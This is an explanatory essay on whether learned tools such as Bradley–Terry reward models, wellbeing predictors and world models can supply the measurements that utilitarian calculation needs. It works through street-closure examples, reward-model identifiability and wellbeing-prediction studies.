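# Can Machine Learning Make Utility Calculable?

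## What must a calculation of utility contain, and where did earlier ones fail?

Utilitarianism is the family of moral theories on which the right action is the one that does the most good, counting everyone it affects. Utility is a number for how well an outcome goes for a particular person. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer who gave the theory its classic form in the 1780s, wanted legislators to judge laws by adding up these numbers. Attempts to do so have repeatedly lacked an agreed way to measure utility or to put different people and different goods on one scale, and have relied on poor forecasts of what a law would do. Machine learning, which fits models to large amounts of data, now produces numbers that resemble the missing ones: scores for how much people prefer one thing to another, estimates of how happy someone is, and forecasts of what an action will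 cause. People disagree about how close the resemblance is.

### The formula

Written out in full, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σᵢ Σₛ wᵢ × p(s | a) × uᵢ(s)

The sum runs over every person i whom the action a affects and every outcome s it might produce. Here wᵢ is the weight given to person i's utility, p(s | a) is the probability of s if someone does a, and uᵢ(s) is the utility of s for person i. With one person and a weight of 1, this is ordinary expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

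Suppose a council is considering closing a street to through traffic. Asha lives on that street and Tom lives on the next one. If drivers give up the trip, Asha gains a lot and Tom a little. If they drive past Tom's house instead, Asha gains just as much but Tom loses badly. Leaving the street open changes nothing, so it counts as zero for both.

| If the council closes the street | Probability | Asha's utility | Tom's utility | Probability × total |
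|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers give up the trip | 0.7 | +5 | +1 | +4.2 |
| Drivers use Tom's street | 0.3 | +5 | −8 | −0.9 |

With everyone given a weight of 1, closing the street is worth 3.3, so the council should close it. But a mistake in any one term can reverse that decision, even if the others are accurate. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the value to −0.3. With the original probabilities, raising Tom's loss from 8 to 20 also lowers it to −0.3. Changing only Tom's weight, from 1 to 3, lowers it to −0.1.

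The weight on Tom's utility combines two factors. One converts Tom's units of utility into Asha's, and the other expresses a moral view about how much Tom's good should count, for example whether he deserves priority because he is worse off. People can agree on one factor and disagree on the other, but only the product of the two enters the sum.

### What u stands for

Tom's −8 could measure several things. Bentham and the other classical utilitarians took utility to be felt pleasure, with pain counting as negative. A survey researcher might instead use life satisfaction, a person's own judgment of how their life is going overall, typically given as a number from 0 to 10. Decision theorists today mostly mean satisfied preference, so one outcome has more utility for Tom than another if he prefers it.

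These can easily differ. Someone nursing a dying parent may feel wretched most hours of the day, report being fairly satisfied with life, and refuse any offer to be elsewhere. A father who wants his estranged daughter to do well has his preference satisfied if she does, even if he never hears of it and feels nothing. Preferences also need not be self-interested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who would sacrifice his own life to save his child's, and a count of satisfied preferences would treat his death as a gain for him.

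Each meaning also calls for different evidence. Researchers might measure pleasure by asking people how they feel from moment to moment, life satisfaction by giving them a questionnaire, and preference by watching what they choose. There is no reason to expect these measures to give the same number for Tom's noisy street.

### Ranking and distance

Even if everyone agrees to base utility on preference, a calculation needs more than a ranking of outcomes, which is fairly easy to get from a person. Numbers that show only order are ordinal, like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, on which topaz (8) can scratch talc (1) but is not necessarily eight times as hard. The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and getting wet 0, taking the umbrella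 has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it 4.4. The calculation therefore needs cardinal numbers, which also show how large the differences between outcomes are.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive cardinal utilities from choices, building on an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how strong these preferences are, someone offers you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raises the chance of Cardiff until you find the lottery exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at three quarters,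 Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but on either scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

Their theorem states when this works. A person's preferences over lotteries must satisfy four conditions:

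- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into two options, in the same proportion, does not reverse their order.

A person acts as if to maximise the expected value of a utility function if and only if all four conditions hold. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

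Real people break these conditions. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, a draw has 100 tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If the $2,400 that both options pay on those 66 tickets is removed, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Independence rules out this switch, because the 66 tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. No von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function exists for someone who chooses this way. Even where such a function exists, it does not measure pleasure. John Harsanyi used the numbers it assigns to defend utilitarianism, but Binmore (2011), in *Jeremy Bentham*, reports that the economist Amartya Sen refused to count him as a utilitarian because those numbers were not utility in Bentham's sense. Binmore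 himself thinks Bentham would have been delighted with them.

The larger gap is between people. You and I may give identical answers to every question about the three holidays, even if Cardiff would delight me and you would merely dislike it less than the other two. Binmore compares this to reading thermometers in two rooms without knowing whether they use the same scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states the problem exactly. If utility is cardinal but not comparable between people, we can replace each person's uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, using a different positive aᵢ for each person, and lose no information. The utilitarian sum needs the same a for everyone. (The bᵢ can differ, since adding a constant to all of Tom's outcomes changes every action's total equally.) So Tom's +1 and −8 could equally be +3 and −24, and with those numbers the street stays open. Measuring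 each person better does not help. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social one meets a short list of modest conditions, and Sen proved that the result still holds when cardinal numbers without a common unit replace the individual rankings.

### Where the older calculations failed

Bentham set out his procedure in chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. For each person an act affects, he values every pleasure and pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, includes the further pleasures and pains likely to follow from it, and strikes a balance. He then adds up the balances. This is close to the formula, with intensity and duration in u, certainty and after-effects mostly in p, and equal weights. Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the procedure before every judgment,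 only to keep it in view. He also knew that it was weakest at the barrier of measurement, which lies in u. *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism* (Warke, 2000) points out that in 1822 he singled out intensity as the one element that nobody could express precisely.

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) attacked the argument that moving money from rich to poor raises total utility because an extra pound matters less to the rich. The argument depends on comparing satisfaction between people. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A or watch what A does. But Robbins could find no test that would settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000. Examining their blood, he wrote, "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". He still allowed such comparisons. In a 1938 article, which Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring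 the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes at length, he accepted the assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction and insisted only that its justification was more ethical than scientific.

Robbins's objection is about commensuration, which means putting different people's good, or different kinds of good, on one scale. It applies mainly to w in the formula, but also to u, because a single number for Asha already combines her sleep, her safety and her trips to the shops. Warke gives the example of two friends, Ben and Geri, choosing between a bold photography exhibition and a tamer one. They agree on how much beauty, company and irreverence to expect from each show. Ben minds irreverence, so his utility is 9 for the tame show and 6.8 for the bold one. Geri doesn't mind it, and her figures are 6 and 7.2. They disagree because each person's utility weights these things differently,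 and Warke argues that Bentham never thought all pleasures reduce to one generic pleasure.

The remaining barrier is predicting the probabilities, p. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries have known probabilities, but the probabilities of a law's effects must be estimated. Robbins was doubtful about prediction too, and asked what technique could have foreseen the inventions that led to the railway. The estimates must also describe what closing a street would do, which may differ from what we observe on streets that are already closed, since councils may have picked the quiet ones. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, events with a forecast chance of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proves that if forecasts are calibrated separately for outcomes of each level of utility, then maximising expected utility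 also maximises the utility that a person accumulates. Exact calibration of this sort is a very strong assumption, but approximate calibration makes the predicted total approximately right.

### Three learned tools, and two views of them

Developers train a reward model on human judgments, usually comparisons, to give any output or outcome a single score. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe its main use, in the language models behind chatbots. Paid workers pick the better of two answers, and developers fit the reward model to their picks, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the chance that an answer is picked to the difference between the two answers' scores. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. Such a reward model would remove the measurement barrier for utility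 as satisfied preference. Because it gives every kind of answer a single number based on many people's judgments, it would also seem to deal with commensuration.

A wellbeing predictor estimates a person's reported mood or life satisfaction from text, circumstances or behaviour. Researchers train it on people who have answered a survey and can then apply it to people who have not. It also addresses measurement, but for the other two meanings of utility. Its estimates look comparable between people because everyone answers on the same 0 to 10 scale. A world model addresses prediction by learning to predict what follows from an action. If a predictor supplied Asha's and Tom's utilities and a world model supplied the 0.7, the council would only have to find the weights.

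One view is that these tools supply the quantities that Bentham lacked. Robbins accepted that asking people and watching them could settle what they prefer, and the models do both on a scale that no economist of his day could attempt. More data may even settle how much weight each person's utility should get. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, derived social welfare as a weighted sum of individual utilities, and argued that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much factual information there is about the individuals. In an early statement of the reward-modelling programme, Jan Leike and colleagues (2018, quoted by Lambert and colleagues) described the approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", given enough feedback.

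The rival view is that the tools only move the old choices into the data, since somebody still decides what question to ask, whom to ask and how to pool the answers. As *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) points out, fitting one score to people who disagree already aggregates their preferences, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Lambert and colleagues count among the field's presumptions the belief that one model can successfully combine and compare many people's utilities. By presumptions they mean common practice without settled theory behind it. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. They sampled work citing four well-known papers on training models with human feedback, which makes the leaning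 towards preferences unsurprising, but the missing definitions are harder to explain that way.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism, that standard training on human feedback "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people's preferences. As a remedy, it proposes training procedures that maximise total utility within limits such as a cap on the harm to any individual. Someone still has to choose the cap, but making that choice explicit is an improvement.

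We can tell the two views apart by imagining two teams that do the council's calculation with equal care. One asks residents about their mood and counts each resident once; the other asks which street plan they would pick and counts each response once. If the two totals converge as the data grow, there was a quantity to find. If they stay apart however much data the teams collect, the teams' decisions about what to ask and whom to count are determining the answer. The result could well differ between terms of the calculation. A wrong traffic forecast will be apparent within weeks of the closure, but nothing that happens on either street will show that Tom's weight should have been 3.

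## Does a model trained on comparisons measure utility?

Reward models are more directly relevant to u, understood as satisfied preference, than to any other term in the formula. Summing their scores requires the scores to be cardinal, and whether they are depends on how training turns choices into numbers.

### From choices to scores

For each comparison, the developer stores a prompt (such as a question someone typed into a chatbot), the answer a rater picked, and the answer the rater rejected. Nobody has to give a score, which is part of the appeal. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) notes that people often find it much easier to say which of two things they prefer than to grade either one.

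To get scores out of these picks, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater picking A over B is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any gap in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 per cent and a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so if raters pick A 90 per cent of the time, the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

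The scores come from a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. For each comparison the developer computes a loss, −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser), which is close to zero if the winner scores far above the loser and large if it scores below. Training adjusts the network to minimise the total loss. Suppose ten raters compare A with B and nine pick A. If A and B have the same score, the total loss is 6.9. If A scores 2.2 higher, the loss is 3.3, the lowest possible, because the model then gives A a 90 per cent chance of being picked, which matches the raters' choices. If A scores 5 higher, the loss rises to 5.1, because the model gives the tenth rater's choice a chance of less than 1 per cent.

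If all ten raters pick A, no gap between the two options' scores fits best. Widening the gap always lowers the loss a little more, so its size depends on when the developer stops training. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the general condition for a fixed list of options. The scores have a definite best fit only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other (the comparisons are "strongly connected"), which is impossible if some option never wins.

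The Bradley–Terry model is also quite restrictive. If people pick A over B by 9 to 1, and B over C by 9 to 1, the model implies that they pick A over C by 81 to 1. Real choices may not fit this pattern. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when they don't, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Closeness here is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

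In an extreme case, people pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. If the three pairs appear equally often in the training data, A, B and C get the same score, and the model predicts an even split on every pair. If the developer collects far more comparisons of A with B, A scores higher than B, even though people's preferences are the same.

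### The missing zero

Adding 100 to every score does not change any predicted choice, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) calls this invariance to a common shift. It means that comparisons can determine the scores only up to an unknown added constant. Chatbot raters normally compare answers to the same prompt, so this constant can even be different for every prompt.

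Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, shows the effect with an engine that its owner can keep or replace. The example uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. After training, one can calculate the implicit reward from how much the model's probabilities have changed.

| Mileage and action | True reward | Recovered reward |
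|---|---|---|
| Low mileage, keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low mileage, replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High mileage, keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High mileage, replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The gap between keeping and replacing is correct in both situations, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. But the last column makes keeping a worn engine look slightly better than keeping a fresh one, when it is much worse. *ResponseRank* makes the same point about subject matter. If raters compare poems with poems and code with code, but never poems with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with that of a piece of code.

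The council can decide about the street without knowing where zero lies, but zero matters when the options differ in how long something lasts. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a simple task in which a robot loses 1 point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. If 2 points are added to every step, the robot gains 1 point each time, so its best plan is never to reach the goal. People comparing short clips of equal length would make the same choices under either scoring, so the data cannot show which is right. A utilitarian comparing a longer life with a shorter one has the same problem, since whether an extra year adds to the total depends on where zero lies.

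### A unit made of noise

The unit of the score is more troublesome, because a sum of gains and losses depends on it. To see where it comes from, write the formula with one more term:

P(A over B) = σ(β × (u_A − u_B))

Here u is the person's actual utility and β is choice consistency, or how strictly their choices follow that utility. Comparisons determine only the product of β and the utility gap. Developers leave β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a broader one in which every score carries random noise. The derivation assumes, among other things, that the scale of the noise is 1, so a score of 2.2 means 2.2 times that scale.

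Suppose the utility gap between two street plans is 1.1 for Tom. When he is rested, his β is 2 and he picks the plan he prefers 90 per cent of the time. At the end of a long shift, his β is 1 and he picks it 75 per cent of the time. A model trained on the rested Tom's choices puts the plans 2.2 apart, and one trained on the tired Tom's choices puts them 1.1 apart, although his utility gap is the same in both cases. Two people can also differ in β, and adding their scores then gives more weight to the person with the higher β.

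The noise in people's choices is also the only thing that lets us measure the gaps in utility between options. Someone who never slips picks the better option every time, so their choices reveal only the order. Knox and colleagues give a case in which knowing the order is not enough to choose well. A safe action is worth 0, and a risky one has equal chances of leading to a loss of 10 or a win. A perfectly consistent judge ranks the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But one should take the risk if the win is worth 11 and not if it is worth 9.

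How often people choose wrongly between two options is a reasonable measure of the difference in value if they make mistakes mainly because that difference is small. But people also make mistakes because a difference is hard to see, and they choose correctly because a difference is obvious, even when it matters little.

### A spelling mistake and dangerous advice

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, base their argument on this. In one comparison, two answers are identical except that one has a glaring spelling mistake. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters will pick the better answer nearly every time in both. If they do so 99 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 99, or about 4.6, in both cases. The medical correction might even get the smaller gap, since a layperson could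 easily miss a wrong dose but would hardly ever miss a misspelt word.

The relative importance of the two problems matters even if a chatbot should fix both, because training a model to do better on some prompts often makes it worse on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run and found that the loss ended up higher than at the start on 27 per cent of them, even though the total loss fell. Training makes trade-offs between prompts even if no one has decided how to weigh them.

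They state the complaint as a theorem and prove it. No training procedure that sees only which answer won each comparison can select the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of models it might have to choose from. The proof needs just two models and two developers. Both developers agree that model 1 is better on a first prompt and model 2 is better on a second, so their comparison data are identical. But one developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. The procedure must give both developers the same model, so one of them gets the wrong one. The two prompts are like Asha and Tom in the earlier example, because knowing which option is better for each does not settle how to trade one off against the other.

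The theorem's force against ordinary reward models is debatable. It treats each comparison as a fact about which answer is better, whereas the Bradley–Terry model treats choices as random and infers strength of preference from their frequency. Someone who thinks frequency measures importance can accept the theorem and still think the model measures utility. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets typically contain each pair only once, so there is no frequency to observe. But a network pools similar pairs, so it can learn that raters favour correct spelling 99 per cent of the time without seeing any pair twice. The typo and medical advice examples are a stronger argument, because the frequencies there are known and are still a misleading measure of importance.

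### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask labellers directly how strong their preferences are. A labeller reads two answers and states how much they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. Training then minimises the squared difference between this amount and the gap between the two answers' scores. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data and a few assumptions, this always leads to the most preferred model.

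They collected more than 25,000 such judgments from five labellers, and these took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than simple picks. The prices look sensible. In one comparison with a high price of 6.34, the worse answer was just a spreadsheet error message. In another with a low price of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" adequately and one was a little more formal.

A model trained on prices predicted held-out prices with a 56 per cent lower squared error than a model trained on picks. Some of that difference could reflect units more than information, since training on picks leaves the unit arbitrary and squared error depends on the unit. Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the prices cluster more tightly than the logistic curve they take Bradley–Terry to imply. But the logistic curve in Bradley–Terry describes noise in judging a given pair, and the spread of prices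 over thousands of pairs also depends on which pairs the researchers included.

In the most direct test, labellers chose which of two whole models they preferred, where the models differed on only three prompts. Training on prices favoured the labeller's choice in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and training on picks in 83 per cent. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. Prices were right in 44 of these and picks in 16, counting ties as right for both. Picks are therefore usually enough, but prices are much better when strength of preference changes the answer.

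In a simulation that used another reward model as the true utility, training on exact gaps gave a 50 per cent higher average reward than training on picks, though no human labeller supplies exact gaps. With real prices, the gains were smaller. Training on prices produced the preferred answer 51.6 per cent of the time, against 51.1 for training on picks. When each case was weighted by its price, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8. Training on prices did worse on matters of style, 55.6 per cent against 66.7, as one would expect if it gives style less weight. On Arena-Hard, a test of how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, the win rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent.

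These results show that people can report how strong their preferences are and that the reports are informative. Treating the reports as utility requires three further steps, all of which Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge in footnotes.

Using labellers' prices to measure utility assumes that utility is linear in money, so that $5 is worth five times as much as $1. This is close enough for one person and small sums, but it fails for large sums. It also fails between rich and poor, which was the point of the argument that Robbins attacked. The paper proposes dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, which puts everyone's prices in a similar numerical range but assumes that nobody cares more than anyone else.

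The payments are hypothetical too. Economists have long found that people say they would pay more than they actually pay. If everyone exaggerated every price by the same factor, the ratios between prices would stay the same and the training would be unaffected. But if people exaggerate more when a question sounds morally serious, medical corrections will look too valuable compared with typo corrections.

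Finally, the method aims to recover the developer's preferences. Whitfill and Slocum say that they are not combining the preferences of different people. A labeller who would pay $5 to correct some medical advice is judging how good a product is. No one asked the patient who would have followed the advice and who may have far more at stake.

### What a choice expresses

Even with a perfect record of people's choices, we need a theory of what they were judging to interpret those choices. Knox and colleagues study this problem for robots and other systems that act step by step, where raters compare short clips of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues propose instead that people prefer the clip with less regret. The regret of a step is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action taken, and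 the regret of a clip is the sum over its steps. The probability of picking clip A over clip B is then σ(regret of B − regret of A).

The two theories can give opposite answers. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In another, a car escapes the same danger with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward and the first car has not yet been damaged, so the first clip has the higher summed reward. The second clip has the lower regret, because its driver did the best thing possible. Likewise, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has high reward but also high regret.

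To see which theory fits people better, the researchers taught volunteers a delivery game in which a van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. They excluded people who misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate what each theory predicted. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret theory typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 57 per cent, and the summed-reward theory about 54 per cent.

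That is a modest advantage. The gap was wider with little data, but with enough data both theories led to near-perfect driving in this game. The same clicks produce different rewards depending on which theory the developer adopts, and the clicks do not identify the right one. Tom may pick the plan to close the street because he expects a good result, or because he thinks closing it is sensible given what the council knows.

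### Two models built as utility functions

Most developers of reward models want a better chatbot and make no claim about welfare. Two earlier projects set out to learn a utility function, and both treated utility as pleasure.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, included a utilitarianism task in ETHICS, a collection of tests of moral knowledge. Online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant a typical American would consider them for the person involved. For example, eating an apple that turns out to be sour ranks above eating a sour laundry pod. Other workers ranked the pairs again, and the researchers discarded pairs that caused substantial disagreement. They then trained language models on the remaining pairs, about 23,000, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

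The best model ranked 81.9 per cent of new pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50. On a harder set, filtered to remove pairs with superficial clues, it scored 67.4 per cent. GPT-3, which saw only a few examples, scored 73.7 per cent on the first set and 64.8 per cent on the harder one.

The scores were odder than the accuracy suggests. One of the models scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, $101,000 at 14.9 and $101,101 at 11.5. It also scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than being in a severe car accident. The published examples are mostly variations on a single scenario, so perhaps no worker compared anything like a car crash with the end of humanity, and the model had little data for ranking them.

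Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a train from three people to one. The model scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and leaving it at −7.9, which they describe as consistent with utilitarianism. But the model was trained on workers' rankings of how pleasant scenarios were for the person in them. Here that person is the one holding the lever, and the training did not involve adding up the lives on the track.

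*How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) did something similar with 26,670 silent videos from Reddit and Instagram, each about 14 seconds long. Nine people compared each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least eight agreed. Their best model picked the more pleasant video in 86.7 per cent of new pairs. Without earlier training in recognising human actions, the same model reached only 63.4 per cent, so much of its success came from recognising what was happening on screen. The model put whole lists of three or four videos in the right order 44.6 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent by chance.

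The instructions to the raters complicate the claim to measure pleasure. Raters had to choose the video that "other MTurkers" (workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which hosted the study) would find most pleasant, and to use their own view only if they were unsure. The labels therefore record what people believe others enjoy, and a rater who privately enjoys horror clips has a reason to hide it. The ETHICS labels are similar, since workers judged on behalf of a typical person and did not have to live through the scenarios.

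Such comparisons appear to be fairly easy for current models. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset modelled on ETHICS, reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, got more than 90 per cent right in the utilitarianism category. Smaller open models scored between 53 and 68 per cent. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a lower score for the later GPT-5, 67.4 per cent on 400 ETHICS items. But those items come from all of the collection's tasks, including one on virtues where every model tested did worse than it would have by always giving the most common answer, so the score is weak evidence about the utilitarianism task. Models have advanced a lot since GPT-4o, so ranking two clear-cut scenarios by pleasantness is probably close to a solved problem. A model can still do well on pairs when its answers over thousands of scenarios don't fit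 a single sensible scale, as the $101,000 prize shows.

### Predicting the next choice

This kind of training does produce a ranking that extends to new cases. The accuracy figures for scenarios and videos all come from pairs the models had not seen in training. A ranking is enough for many purposes. When a developer has a chatbot write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, for example, only the order of the scores matters. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that a model trained to predict raters' picks accurately will, with high probability, also order answers much as the underlying utility does, even if its predicted probabilities are inaccurate. Rawat cautions that comparisons support conclusions only about the kinds of options they cover.

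*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that a model can predict choices without measuring utility. It treats utility as a weighted sum of an option's features, such as the size and quietness of a flat. If people choose without error, a moderate number of comparisons is enough to predict their future choices. If their choices are noisy, prediction can take impractically many comparisons, although it remains feasible under certain conditions on the noise and the spread of the options. Recovering the weights can be infeasible even when choices are free of error. For example, if one flat in every pair is both larger and quieter than the other, any positive weights predict every choice correctly, so the comparisons can't be used to work out how much space someone would give up for quiet.

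The obstacle is that the researcher can't choose which pairs to compare. Ge and colleagues prove that a researcher who can choose them can recover the weights efficiently, even from noisy answers. For instance, the researcher could offer a large noisy flat against a small quiet one and adjust the sizes until the person can hardly decide, much as the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam fixed the value of Bangkok. The overall unit is still a convention, because Ge and colleagues require the weights to add up to 1.

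## How well can models predict a person's wellbeing?

A wellbeing predictor learns from numerical ratings. For example, someone rates their satisfaction with life at 7 out of 10, and training adjusts the model to predict that 7. The ratings give the predictions a fixed scale, which comparisons cannot provide, and make it easy to check the model's accuracy on people who were not in the training data. This check does not test whether the ratings measure wellbeing.

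Published results range from nearly perfect to nearly useless, mainly because researchers attempt three very different tasks. Some predict people's wellbeing ratings from what they write about their own wellbeing. Others predict the ratings from circumstances such as health, income and marriage. A third group tries to infer them from behaviour that a phone or watch records during everyday life.

### Reading the scores

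The usual measure of accuracy is R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model's predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is person i's rating, ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ is the average rating. The fraction divides the model's total squared error by the total from guessing the average for everyone. Suppose three people give ratings of 4, 7 and 10. Guessing the average, 7, for each person produces squared errors of 9, 0 and 9. A model that predicts 6, 7 and 8 produces 4, 0 and 4, so its R² is 1 − 8/18, or 0.56. R² can fall below zero on new people, which means the model does worse than guessing the average.

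R² makes predictions sound more precise than they are. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a model with an R² of 0.1 still has a typical error of 1.9 points, and one with an R² of 0.3 has a typical error of 1.7. Some studies instead report the correlation r between predictions and ratings. The square of r is the highest R² those predictions could reach through rescaling.

Even an ideal model would not reach an R² of 1, because people answer the same question differently on different days. If a rating is a lasting state plus passing noise, the correlation between two answers from the same people equals the share of variation that comes from the lasting state. In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) take a figure of 0.59 for life satisfaction from earlier research and treat it as the ceiling for R².

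### What people write

Models predict wellbeing best when people have just described how their life is going. *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (Kjell, Sikström and colleagues, 2022) used answers from 608 Americans recruited online. One question was "Overall in your life, are you satisfied or not?", and another was the same question about harmony, meaning how well the parts of a life fit together. People answered each question in ten descriptive words and again in free text, then filled in a five-item questionnaire on each topic. The researchers used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to turn the answers into lists of numbers, then fitted a regression to predict the questionnaire scores from those numbers.

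Among people whose data were not used to fit the models, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.80 for life satisfaction and 0.85 for harmony. Much of the improvement over older methods came from taking each word's context into account. Using only the free-text answers about satisfaction, BERT's predictions correlated with scores at 0.74, compared with 0.46 for an older method that ignored word order.

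Kjell and colleagues conclude that their predictions approach the theoretical limit, because the predictions match questionnaire scores about as closely as people's scores match when they retake the questionnaires (correlations of 0.82 to 0.84 for satisfaction and 0.71 to 0.77 for harmony). This comparison slightly favours the predictions because people wrote and rated in one sitting, so a passing mood could affect both, whereas a retest happens at another time. This may be why the correlations for harmony exceeded the retest figures. For satisfaction, a correlation of 0.80 means an R² of at most 0.64, while the ceiling on R² for this questionnaire is about 0.83 by the reasoning that Oparina and colleagues use.

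The predictions also distinguished satisfaction from harmony less well than people's actual scores did. Those scores correlated at 0.85, but the predicted scores correlated at 0.96. A model trained specifically to predict the difference between satisfaction and harmony scores reached a correlation of only 0.34. BERT's predictions mostly reflected whether someone thought life was going well.

This method still requires asking people about their wellbeing, and Tom would have to write a paragraph about his satisfaction with life instead of ticking a number. Using text that people had already written for other reasons would save them this effort, but the predictions are less accurate. In *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness*, Bonner, Cho and colleagues (2026) collected the Facebook posts of 2,644 Americans in full-time work who had also rated how happy their lives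 had been. Predictions from the posts had a correlation of 0.27 with the ratings, or an R² of about 0.07, and adding the posts to a model that already included age, gender, income and education did not improve it. Their method counted topics and categories of words, so a modern language model might make more accurate predictions from the same posts. Kjell and colleagues cite an earlier study of social media that reached a correlation of 0.57 for life satisfaction, which is still far below what prompted answers achieve.

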